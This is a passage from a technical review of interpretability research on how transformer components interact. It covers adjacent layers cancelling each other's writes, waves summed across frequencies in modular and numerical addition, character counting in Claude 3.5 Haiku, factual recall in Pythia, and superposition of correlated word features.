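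The approximation is also reliable only for small changes. Its error was about 5% when the earlier write changed by less than a tenth of its length, but a claim about reversing the write concerns the whole write. One could test this directly by removing one of these directions from the earlier write and checking whether the second layer's write changes by the predicted amount.

Fernando and Guitchounts found almost no match between the directions into which one layer's step sends the largest changes and those to which the next layer's step is most sensitive. Their measurement would probably miss layer correction, even though the result seems to conflict with it. If a layer fully reverses a direction, its response cancels the carried-over part of the stream, so that direction is among those to which the step is least sensitive.

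### The propose-and-reject hypothesis

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which can draw on more context, removes the ones that don't fit. They call this the *propose-and-reject* hypothesis. In their example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", and the next might remove all but "million".

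The hypothesis fits much of the evidence. It accounts for the mix of reversal and reinforcement in the eigenvalues, the larger number of corrections later in a text, and the concentration of opposition in the part of the network where layers are thought to gather information about each token. But Patrawala and colleagues state that they did not explicitly test it. No one has interpreted the eigenvectors as features, so we don't know whether the reversed directions in an example like "1,808,202" represent wrong candidates. They could equally be information that the second layer has used and no longer needs. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to identify what the reversed directions represent and show that the same direction survives in contexts where it is correct.

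### Other explanations

A layer that reads a normalised input has no information about the stream's length, but that length affects how far the layer's write turns the stream. A write of length 5 at right angles to the stream turns a stream of length 10 by about 27 degrees and one of length 100 by only about 3 degrees. Layers might therefore learn to overshoot, writing too much so that the write has an effect even when the stream is long, with the next layer removing the excess.

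Patrawala and colleagues concluded that this explanation is not enough. Correcting an overshoot should shrink the previous write as a whole, not reverse some parts and reinforce others. The opposition is also strong in OLMo 2, where the attention blocks and MLPs read the stream without normalising it first, and it is more pronounced in Gemma 2 than in the original Gemma. But both OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 normalise the output of each block, which makes every write about the same length. A block with little to add still has to write a vector of the usual length, and the next layer may then need to remove some of it. Overshoot could therefore persist in these models for a different reason.

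A layer can keep the stream shorter by writing against it. The stream tends to grow as layers add to it, and a longer stream makes each new write count for less. *Revisiting Residual Connections* (Oh, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports something like this in small vision transformers, which classify images. Partway through training, the length of the stream typically peaked and then fell, while the cosine between each block's output and the stream dropped and often became negative.

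They then trained networks in which each block could add only the part of its output at right angles to the stream. The accuracy of a larger vision transformer on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose from 71.09% to 75.45%. Gains were smaller and less consistent in convolutional networks. These image models could therefore perform well without writing directly against the stream, and preventing it helped.

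This result doesn't carry over easily to layer correction, because a block can remove the previous layer's write by adding a vector perpendicular to the stream. For example, suppose the stream is $3p + q$, where $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $q$ is the latest write. Adding $\tfrac{1}{3}p - q$ removes $q$, even though the added vector is perpendicular to the stream. Length control also doesn't explain why the language models show consistent opposition only between neighbouring layers, since a layer that shortened the whole stream would usually write against many earlier layers.

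A standard transformer layer can only add to the residual stream. To change a value from 3 to 1, it has to compute the current value and add −2. Opposing writes may simply be how such a network changes values written by earlier layers, and a network that could overwrite values directly might not need them.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, built a transformer with this ability. Each attention block or MLP chooses a direction $k$ of length 1, and two small additional branches choose a target value $v$ and a strength $\beta$ between 0 and 2. The stream $x$ then becomes

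$$x + \beta\,(v - k \cdot x)\,k.$$

When $\beta$ is 1, this replaces the current value along $k$ with $v$ and leaves everything orthogonal to $k$ unchanged. In the example above, $k \cdot x$ is 3 and $v$ is 1, so the update subtracts 2 without the block having to calculate the difference.

The first models compared had about 124 million parameters and were trained on 49 billion tokens. The validation loss, measured on text held out of training, was 2.8543 for the standard design and 2.8482 for the new one. Removing the erasing term $k \cdot x$ alone from the new design raised its loss to 2.8608, worse than the standard design. At about 354 million parameters, the new design's loss was only 0.0014 lower than the standard one's. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be partly luck.

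These results suggest that an easy way to erase is useful, at least in the smaller model. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether neighbouring layers oppose each other less in the new design, so the results don't show that layer correction makes up for the lack of an easy way to erase. Patrawala and colleagues propose a version of this comparison. They suggest that if a change to the architecture reduced both the opposition and the loss, the opposition would probably be due to architectural constraints and not the most efficient solution.

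### The missing loss measurement

Layer correction passes the training, dependence and chance tests, but Patrawala and colleagues did not measure how removing it affects the loss. It is therefore a learned and very common response, but not yet an established case of deliberate interference. GPT-2 and Phi work without it, but that doesn't tell us whether the models that have it would do worse if it were removed.

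The scaling experiment could be extended into a rough loss test. With $\alpha$ set to −1, the second layer computes its write without reading the first layer's. Researchers could add this altered write to the normal stream, which still contains the first layer's write, then run the remaining layers and measure the loss. But this would also remove every other effect of the first layer's write on the second layer's computation, so a higher loss would not show that the cancellation itself helped.

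A cleaner test would leave the second layer's input unchanged and remove only the part of its write that cancels the reversed directions. As a control, the researchers could remove an equally large part of the write in other directions. If the loss rose more than in the control, the cancellation would be useful. If the loss stayed the same or fell, the cancellation would be unnecessary or harmful.

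## Adding weak signals that agree only on the right answer

Components' writes to the residual stream can also reinforce one another. Several components each favour the right answer along with some wrong ones, but the wrong ones differ between components, so only the right answer gains from all of them. The sum can therefore pick out the right answer even when every write is weak. The clearest examples are small networks trained on modular addition, where a few lines of trigonometry describe most of the computation.

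### Modular addition with waves

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. With modulus $p$, the numbers run from 0 to $p-1$, and the answer is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. If $p$ is 7, then $5+4=2$.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer solves this task. It places each number on a circle and turns addition into rotation. It does this at several frequencies at once, where a wave of frequency $k$ completes $k$ cycles as the number goes from 0 to $p$. Writing $\omega_k = 2\pi k/p$, the steps are:

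1. The embedding represents $a$ and $b$ by $\cos(\omega_k a)$, $\sin(\omega_k a)$, $\cos(\omega_k b)$ and $\sin(\omega_k b)$ for a few values of $k$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as $\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$.
3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute
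$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\omega_k(a+b))\cos(\omega_k c) + \sin(\omega_k(a+b))\sin(\omega_k c).$$
This step is linear, because $\cos(\omega_k c)$ and $\sin(\omega_k c)$ are fixed numbers for each candidate.
4. The logit of $c$ is the sum of these cosines over the frequencies.

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. At a wrong answer, the cosines take different values and tend to cancel. The table shows this for $p=7$ with frequencies 1, 2 and 3. "Off by 1" covers the two candidates one step from the right answer around the circle, "off by 2" covers the two candidates two steps away, and so on.

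| Frequency | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| $k=3$ | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With $k=1$ alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its nearest rival. With all three frequencies, it scores 3.5 higher than every rival. Having more terms explains only part of this improvement, since three copies of the $k=1$ wave would give the right answer 3 and its nearest rival 1.87, a gap of 1.13. The rest comes from the three frequencies giving high scores to different wrong answers.

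The sums in the last row are exact. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the average of the waves over all $p$ frequencies, including the constant wave $k=0$, is 1 at the right answer and 0 everywhere else. Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ have the same cosine, so for $p=7$ the constant wave plus twice the sum of the other three must equal 7 or 0. The sum of those three is therefore 3 at the right answer and −0.5 everywhere else.

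### The 2023 network

Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of 113 and a transformer with one layer, four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and no normalisation. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The trained network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

At modulus 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some of the other candidates. The $k=14$ wave has a value of 1 at the right answer and 0.998 at the candidates eight places away. Every other frequency also has candidates this close to the right answer in value, because 113 is prime. But these candidates are in different places for different frequencies. At eight places away, for example, the $k=35$ wave is −0.99. If all five waves have equal weight, their sum is 5 at the right answer and at most about 2.6 elsewhere.

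A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with that sum, the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so the part of the logits that the sum leaves out was slightly harmful. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Four more networks trained with different random seeds each relied on three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run.

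The pattern also passes the training test. The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but did badly on unseen pairs until much later, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked what the loss would be if the logits contained only the five frequencies the network ended up using. This loss began to fall well before the ordinary loss on unseen pairs, so the waves were forming while the network still appeared only to have memorised. Barez and colleagues say this kind of tracking has been demonstrated most completely for grokking.

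The number of frequencies a network uses depends on how it is trained. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention, on every pair of numbers modulo 23, and it used all 11 available frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared standard training with a different learning rule in experiments with modulus 31. Both networks relied on a small set of frequencies, but the one trained with the other rule relied on more of them.

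### Competing accounts of how the waves form

Since 2023, researchers have mainly disagreed about the second step, how the network combines separate waves for $a$ and $b$ into a wave for $a+b$. Zhong and colleagues proposed that year that transformers differ in how they do this. In a "Clock" network, attention multiplies the waves, which adds the angles. In a "Pizza" network, attention only adds the two points on the circle as vectors. The direction of that sum depends on $a+b$, but its length depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are, so the signal is weak for some pairs.

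In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the two kinds of network are really the same. They examined the inputs to MLP neurons in networks with modulus 59, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each kind. In both, the inputs to neurons sharing a frequency formed the disc that vector addition produces, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the Clock form is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They also cite McCracken and colleagues, who describe the whole computation as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders under several divisors.

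In these accounts, the network still sums over frequencies at the end. If anything, that sum matters more in the Pizza account, because a pair of numbers that gives a weak signal at one frequency can give a strong one at another.

He and colleagues add that cancellation happens within each frequency too. In their network, each neuron has one frequency $\omega$ and a phase $\phi$, which shifts its wave along the number line. Its input is $\cos(\omega a + \phi) + \cos(\omega b + \phi)$, and it writes $\cos(\omega c + 2\phi)$ to the logit of each candidate $c$, so its output phase is twice its input phase. For their theory they replaced the ReLU with squaring, which lets us multiply out one neuron's contribution to the logit of $c$:

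$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos(\omega(a+b-c)) + \cos(\omega(a+b+c)+4\phi) + 2\cos(\omega c + 2\phi)\Big].$$

Only the first term in the brackets is useful. The other two can together be three times as large, so a single neuron can contribute more noise than signal. But only the unwanted terms depend on the phase $\phi$, so across four neurons with phases 45 degrees apart they sum to exactly zero, while the useful terms add up. He et al. found phases spread almost evenly around the circle at each frequency, and describe the effect as majority voting.

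The weakness of the Pizza account is the factor in front of the brackets, which shrinks for some pairs $a$ and $b$. Summing over frequencies only partly removes this weakness. For $p=7$, $a=1$ and $b=2$, the average over evenly spread phases, summed over the three frequencies, is 1.25 for the right answer, 0.375 for the candidates $2a$ and $2b$, and −0.5 for the rest. He and colleagues therefore say that the network approximates a "flawed indicator function", but the right answer still has a value well above the others.

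*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for ReLU neurons with random phases. If each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1 as neurons are added. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same relation between phases, and an even spread of frequencies and phases, in networks trained on a generalised form of modular addition.

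### Number addition in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text also represent numbers with waves. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. As the number varies, the residual stream at its position stays close to a helix, which combines a straight line that tracks the number's size with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

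These periods complement one another more obviously than the frequencies in modular addition do. Suppose the answer is 63. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 63 and 73, so it can identify the last digit but not the tens digit. A wave of period 100 is 0.81 at 73 but 0.998 at 64, so it barely separates 63 from its neighbours. With equal weights, the four waves add up to 4 at 63, 3.81 at 73 and 1.12 at 64. They also add up to 4 at 163, which only the straight line can rule out. In GPT-J the weights are not equal, and the longer periods have larger waves, which would widen the gap between 63 and 73.

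A circular arrangement is weak evidence by itself, because word statistics can produce one too. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore tested whether the models use the helix. They ran a model on one sum, replaced the residual stream at the first number with its value from a second sum, and measured how much the logit of the second sum's answer rose. They repeated this with approximations of that value. In GPT-J, the full replacement raised the logit by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix achieved 86% of that gain, the circles without the straight line 82%, and a polynomial with the same number of terms 37%. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where it achieved 66%.

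They also traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered from 0. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and MLPs 19 to 27 mainly turn it into logits. Eleven of the MLPs account for 95% of the effect of all 28. The model could still complete 80% of the prompts when all but 1% of the neurons were set to their averages. Replacing the inputs to the remaining 1% with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance.

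Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs build the new helix. They call the process a Clock algorithm, but the dispute over the small networks shows how hard it is to identify an algorithm from representations alone. The helix for $a+b$ also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Nikankin and colleagues describe arithmetic in language models as a collection of heuristics implemented by particular neurons. In that account, many neurons also contribute partial information, but they don't share a single algorithm.

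### Counting the characters in a line

In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line will break, although its input tokens don't directly show how long the line is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model keeps a running count of the characters in the current line, compares the count with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word will fit.

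The model represents the character count as a curve in the residual stream, with each value from 1 to 150 at a different point. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between these points. Several attention heads in the first layer build the curve together. Each head attends to the previous newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. It writes a rough estimate based on an average of about four characters per token, adjusted for whether the recent tokens are longer or shorter than usual. The heads make this switch at different distances from the newline, so each is informative over a different part of the line.

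Each of these heads writes almost entirely along one direction, and the curve appears only in their sum. Gurnee and colleagues compared the sum with 150 learned directions, one for each possible count, and took the best match as the estimated count. Five heads in the first layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.93 with the true count, and 11 heads across the first two layers gave 0.97. These figures measure how well the heads' outputs predict the count, not how much of the line-breaking behaviour the heads explain.

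The comparison with the line width works similarly. "Boundary heads" respond when the current character count is a little below the width of earlier lines, and each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. One head writes nearly the same vector with 5 characters left as with 17, so its output alone could not distinguish the two. The outputs of two other heads in the same layer vary most over other ranges of distance. The sum of the three outputs follows a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced points, so each distance has its own position on the curve.

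Interventions confirm that the model uses these representations. Zeroing the dimensions that hold the character count had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a newline. In one prompt, the line had reached 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Replacing the count with the average vector for a different count changed whether the model broke the line, and six dimensions were enough.

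Packing the representation's 150 points into six dimensions also creates overlap that does not help. Some distant counts have a positive cosine, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to interference weights. These false matches carry over into the boundary heads' attention scores, but the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, keeps them from doing much harm. We don't know how far these details extend to other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-breaking test on openly available models and reports that size alone does not determine how well a model does.

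### Recalling a fact

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found reinforcement in a task with no numbers at all. They gave Pythia-2.8b prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and used direct logit attribution to see which components raised the logit of "Italy". They sorted these components into four groups:

- *Subject heads* attend to "Colosseum" and raise words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
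- *Relation heads* attend to "country" and raise many countries, without favouring the right one.
- *Mixed heads* attend to both parts of the prompt and do both jobs.
- The *MLPs* at the last position also raise many countries.

Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". If these three tokens are the only candidates, either group alone leaves "Italy" tied for first with a probability of 47%. Together they give "Italy" a logit of 4 and the other two a logit of 2, which raises the probability of "Italy" to 79%.

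The subject heads often contribute irrelevant facts. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that these errors persist because adding up several simple mechanisms takes fewer steps than first working out which fact is relevant, and because raising a wrong word's score does little harm as long as the right word ends up with a much higher one.

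Over 106 prompts covering ten relations, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered that logit, so they describe only how the positive contributions were divided. In all of these prompts, the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions.

Chughtai and colleagues then used path patching to remove each group's direct effect on the logits, which avoids most self-repair. For the "in the country of" prompts, the loss was 0.51 before any removal. It rose by 250% without the subject heads, 710% without the relation heads, 375% without the mixed heads and 207% without the MLPs. These increases varied by relation. For prompts about a food's main nutrient, removing the relation heads raised the loss by only 11%.

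Attention heads may have less distinct roles in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, one relation head increased the score of the correct sport for each athlete, apparently because information about the athlete had already moved to the words describing the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from those words to the athlete's name, the head increased the scores of the same sports for every athlete. The larger model had therefore combined some of the evidence before the final sum.

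### Interference or ordinary addition?

Any linear classifier adds up weak evidence. A spam filter, for example, might add a score for each suspicious word in an email, and nobody would say that the words interfere. One could argue that the networks in this section also simply add separable features, and that "constructive interference" is a metaphor from physics.

Modular addition is the best support for this view. In the $p=7$ example, the $k=1$ and $k=2$ waves are two lists of seven logits. Their product is 1 at the right answer, and their products at the six wrong answers add up to −1, so their dot product and cosine are both zero. The waves therefore do not overlap by the measure used for writes elsewhere, and a component could read one without picking up any of the other. Each wave by itself also ranks the right answer first. In GPT-J's number helix, the directions for different periods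 are mostly at right angles too.

The opposite view is that the waves have to be considered together. Every frequency contributes to a candidate's logit, and the gap between the right answer and its rivals depends on how the waves combine. We can isolate this effect by holding the total amplitude of the waves fixed. With modulus 113, five equally weighted waves reach the loss that Nanda and colleagues measured if each has an amplitude of about 7. A single frequency with the whole amplitude of 35 would give the right answer a probability of only about 13%. To match the five waves, it would need an amplitude of about 10,000, and weight decay penalises the large weights this would take. This comparison is more informative than deleting a frequency, because deletion removes both the frequency's support for the right answer and its cancellation of the wrong ones.

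Both descriptions of the frequencies are correct, but deliberate interference requires the writes to overlap, and these waves don't, so by that definition the sum over frequencies is ordinary addition. The character-counting heads are similar, since much of what they achieve comes from writing along different directions. In factual recall, the writes do overlap. In the "Italy" example, the subject heads' and relation heads' contributions to the logits have a cosine of 0.5. But all of that overlap comes from both groups supporting the right answer, so there is no separate interaction to remove, and calling it interference adds little to saying that the model combines two kinds of evidence.

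The neurons within a single frequency in modular addition are a stronger example of computing through interference. All their output weights lie in one plane, and two neurons whose phases differ by 90 degrees write in exactly opposite directions. Their unwanted $2\phi$ terms cancel, while their useful terms add. This cancellation is necessary, because if every neuron in the $p=7$ example had a phase of zero, the highest score for $1+2$ would go to 0 instead of 3.

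It is less clear that training arranged the cancellation. He and colleagues show that frequencies compete within each neuron and that the random starting weights largely determine which one dominates. Random phases would also cancel much of the noise without any coordination between neurons, so the even spread of phases is weak evidence that the cancellation was learned. The doubled output phase is better evidence of learning. If each neuron's output phase were unrelated to its input phase, the useful terms would point in random directions and cancel along with the noise, so training had to produce the agreement between neurons.

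## Overlap that helps when features occur together

In modular addition, every pair of numbers is equally common, so one number gives no information about the other. But in text, a passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that a network can use such correlations by storing related features along overlapping directions, so that each helps reconstruct the others.

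### When interference follows the signal

The networks in this study resemble those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. With $d$ features stored in $m$ dimensions, and feature $i$ stored along a direction $w_i$, the recovered value is

$$\hat f_i = \sigma\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big),$$

where $b_i$ is a bias and $\sigma$ is either a ReLU or nothing at all. The first term is the signal from the feature itself, and the sum is interference from all the others.

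If the features are independent, the other values carry no information about $f_i$, so the interference is noise for the ReLU to filter out.

Now suppose that the $d$ values vary together so closely that they always lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace. In other words, their covariance matrix, which records how each pair varies together, has a rank of at most $m$. A network without a ReLU can then recover every value exactly. If we measure each feature from its average, the bias drops out, and setting $\hat f_i = f_i$ gives

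$$\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j = (1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)\, f_i.$$

The interference is now proportional to the signal, and it adds exactly the amount that the reading loses because $w_i$ has length less than 1.

The smallest example has two features that always occur together at the same strength, stored in one dimension. Both have the same direction and a length of $1/\sqrt{2}$. When both features are 1, the stored number is $\sqrt{2}$, and reading either feature back gives $\sqrt{2} \times 1/\sqrt{2} = 1$. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from its partner. Opposite directions, +1 and −1, would be useless here because the features would cancel every time they occurred.

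The shared direction fails when only the first feature occurs. The stored number is then $1/\sqrt{2}$ and both readings are ½, when they should be 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. A negative bias can't fix this, because any bias that removed the false reading would also remove the true one, which is identical.

The benefit of this overlap therefore depends on new data having much the same correlations as the training data. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) describes a related problem in features learned from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects. The directions for attributes that often occur together, such as "shiny" and "metal", overlapped much more than random directions would, so combinations of features broke down sooner.

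### Why training might favour it

Shared directions allow shorter vectors, which matters when training uses weight decay. Filtering out interference requires a squared length of about 1 for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to about $d$. In the exact low-rank solution, they add up to $m$. The squared lengths are the diagonal entries of the matrix of dot products $W^\top W$, so their sum equals the sum of its eigenvalues. This matrix is a projection onto $m$ dimensions, so $m$ of its eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0. In the two-feature example, the total is 1 for the shared direction and 2 for the opposed pair.

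With 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the total squared length would be 200 instead of 10,000, an average of 0.02 per feature. By the formula above, 98% of a typical feature's reading would come from interference. This is only a limiting case, because real text doesn't fit exactly into 200 dimensions. But it shows why weight decay and a tight bottleneck (a small $m$) both favour helpful overlap.

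Prieto and colleagues first tested this with 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, each tending to occur with its neighbours. A network without a ReLU placed the features according to the cycle. A network with a ReLU did the same when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it switched to opposed pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. The best arrangement therefore depends on the number of dimensions as well as on the correlations.

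### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

The main experiment, called Bag-of-Words Superposition, uses real text. Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most common words in WikiText-103, leaving out words such as prepositions. Each sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that record which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The researchers trained networks with a ReLU to compress and reconstruct about 1.6 million of these samples. Because the features are the words, they knew the true features and could read their directions from the weights, whereas in a language model they would have to estimate both.

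With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clustering was weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, as the argument about lengths predicts. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly fell into sensible clusters, so a word's place in a cluster doesn't show that the network has stored it accurately.

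The network's directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the two patterns that best summarise how the months vary across the samples already place them in a circle. The directions for seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with those for the months in which the words are common.

This arrangement lets "December" help reconstruct "Christmas". When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network gives it a value of just 0.2. In 81% of the held-out samples that contain the word, interference brings the value closer to 1. A passage that lists all the months doesn't produce a false "Christmas", because directions spread around a circle nearly cancel when added.

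This overlap helps when the word is present, but the bias and ReLU still have to filter it out when the word is absent. Suppose that a word's own signal is 0.7, related words add 0.5 when they are present, and the bias is −0.5. The reading is then 0.7 when the word appears in its usual context and 0.2 when it appears by itself. If the related words appear without it, their contribution cancels the bias and the reading is 0.

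The strongest evidence that the overlap is useful comes from rarer words. For "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, the network's $R^2$ on held-out text was above 0.5, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When each word was the only one in the input, its $R^2$ was close to zero. This comparison is close to the loss test because it removes only the interference and keeps the weights and biases the same. The held-out text also includes passages without these words, so the held-out scores already count any false readings that the interference causes.

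By that test the overlap is deliberate interference, even though it exists because the network is short of dimensions. With one dimension per word, it could reconstruct everything perfectly without any overlap. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the overlap disappeared earlier for some words than for others. The directions for the months approached right angles while those for Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Such cases count as interference under only one of the two definitions that Olah and colleagues considered. The connection from "December" to "Christmas" would be absent from an ideal network with unlimited dimensions, yet removing it from the actual network would increase the loss.

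### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues classify features by the kind of decoder needed to recover them. They say a set of features is in superposition if each one overlaps with at least one other and some decoder can recover them all to within a chosen tolerance. A feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder is enough, and in *non-linear superposition* if only a non-linear decoder, such as one with a ReLU, can reach the tolerance.

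Shi and colleagues show how large the difference can be for an opposed pair of independent features. If each is on with probability $p$, a ReLU decoder recovers each one with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

or about 0.99 when $p$ is 1%. No linear decoder can do better than 0.5, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in the stored number comes from the other feature. For two features that always occur together, a linear decoder has an $R^2$ of 1.

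The months were in linear superposition. None of their directions were at right angles to each other, and a linear decoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Using a threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition in a network with 800 dimensions. The 522 words were all among the most frequent.

Comparing a word's reconstruction with and without its context is more informative than these counts, which don't measure how many words benefit from overlap. A frequent word that has a direction almost to itself passes the linear test if it overlaps slightly with some other word. A word in non-linear superposition may get most of its reading from related words and need the ReLU only to remove false positives.

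### Why the 2022 toy models looked different

Elhage and colleagues had already trained toy models on correlated features, in pairs that were always on or off together. They found that partners overlapped when there was no room to keep them at right angles. With two pairs in two dimensions, the features in each pair were at right angles. With three pairs, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became more common, partners merged into a single direction for their sum, like the two features in the example above. Features that never occurred together, and so could not cancel each other, ended up in opposite directions.

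A larger network represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Features within each set were nearly at right angles to each other, and the overlap was between features from different sets. This is almost the reverse of the word clusters, where related features overlap most.

Much of the difference comes from the data. In the 2022 experiments, two correlated features switched on together, but each one's strength was drawn separately, so one feature's strength was a poor guide to the other's and overlap within a pair added noise. Prieto and colleagues point out that these data varied substantially in every direction, so a network could not summarise them with a few shared patterns. Text is easier to summarise this way because many words depend on the same topics. The compression was also much stronger in the word experiments, with 50 words per dimension in the smallest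 network shown, compared with two features per dimension in the ten-dimensional toy model. Correlation alone therefore doesn't determine whether features will overlap.

### Does this happen in language models?

Like the 2022 toy task, Bag-of-Words Superposition tests only how a network stores features, not how it computes with them. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer on WikiText-103, and its word directions formed similar clusters and a circle of months. But the transformer's task was to list the words that had appeared so far, which is still a form of reconstruction.

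Language models have clusters and circles too, but the same shapes can arise in other ways. The circles in modular addition appear even though the inputs are uncorrelated, because the network needs sines and cosines for its calculation. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to judge the direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once in its data, yet its internal representations formed a map. Keeping only the directions that represented the cities' coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. They call such features *value-coding* because the position along a direction represents a quantity such as latitude, whereas ordinary *presence-coding* features show whether something, such as a word, is present.

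Word statistics can also produce a circle when there is no shortage of dimensions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) analyses word embeddings, which are vectors trained so that their dot products reflect how often words occur together. If how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, the main patterns in the statistics are waves. The two slowest are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle a year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. The proof assumes that the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce the statistics fully.

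The circle also survived when Karkada and colleagues deleted every statistic linking one month to another. They attribute this to words such as "ski" and "beach", which carry the same seasonal information. They found similar circles inside language models, where the circle became clearer from layer to layer if the prompt showed that "May" meant the month. These results support the idea that co-occurrence shapes the geometry, but they also make a circle weaker evidence of useful interference. In word embeddings, the overlap reproduces the statistics that the embeddings are trained to match, whether or not it helps a later component read anything.

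Overlap could also help a language model in other ways. If "December" slightly raises the reading for "Christmas", that would be an error in the autoencoder's task, but it may help a language model predict "Christmas" before the word appears. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) finds meaningful overlap among a small set of semantic features in language models and links it to a 1986 argument by Hinton and colleagues that overlapping representations generalise automatically. A component that has learned to respond to one feature will also respond partly to others stored nearby.

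Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, came closer to measuring interference in a real model. They define the *effective interference* between two dictionary features as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j],$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions, $z_i$ and $z_j$ are their activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. Two features with a large overlap therefore score zero if they are never active together. Adding these scores over all pairs gives the difference between the average squared length of the rebuilt activation and what its parts would contribute separately. In the example of two features that always occur together, each part has a squared length of ½ and their sum has a squared length of 2, so interference accounts for half of the total.

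They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia-160M after layer 8. In the versions that could read and write each feature along different directions, positive and negative interactions together amounted to about 40–50% of the squared length. The positive interactions were larger, leaving a net positive contribution of 15–25%. Other researchers' sparse autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B also showed substantial interference.

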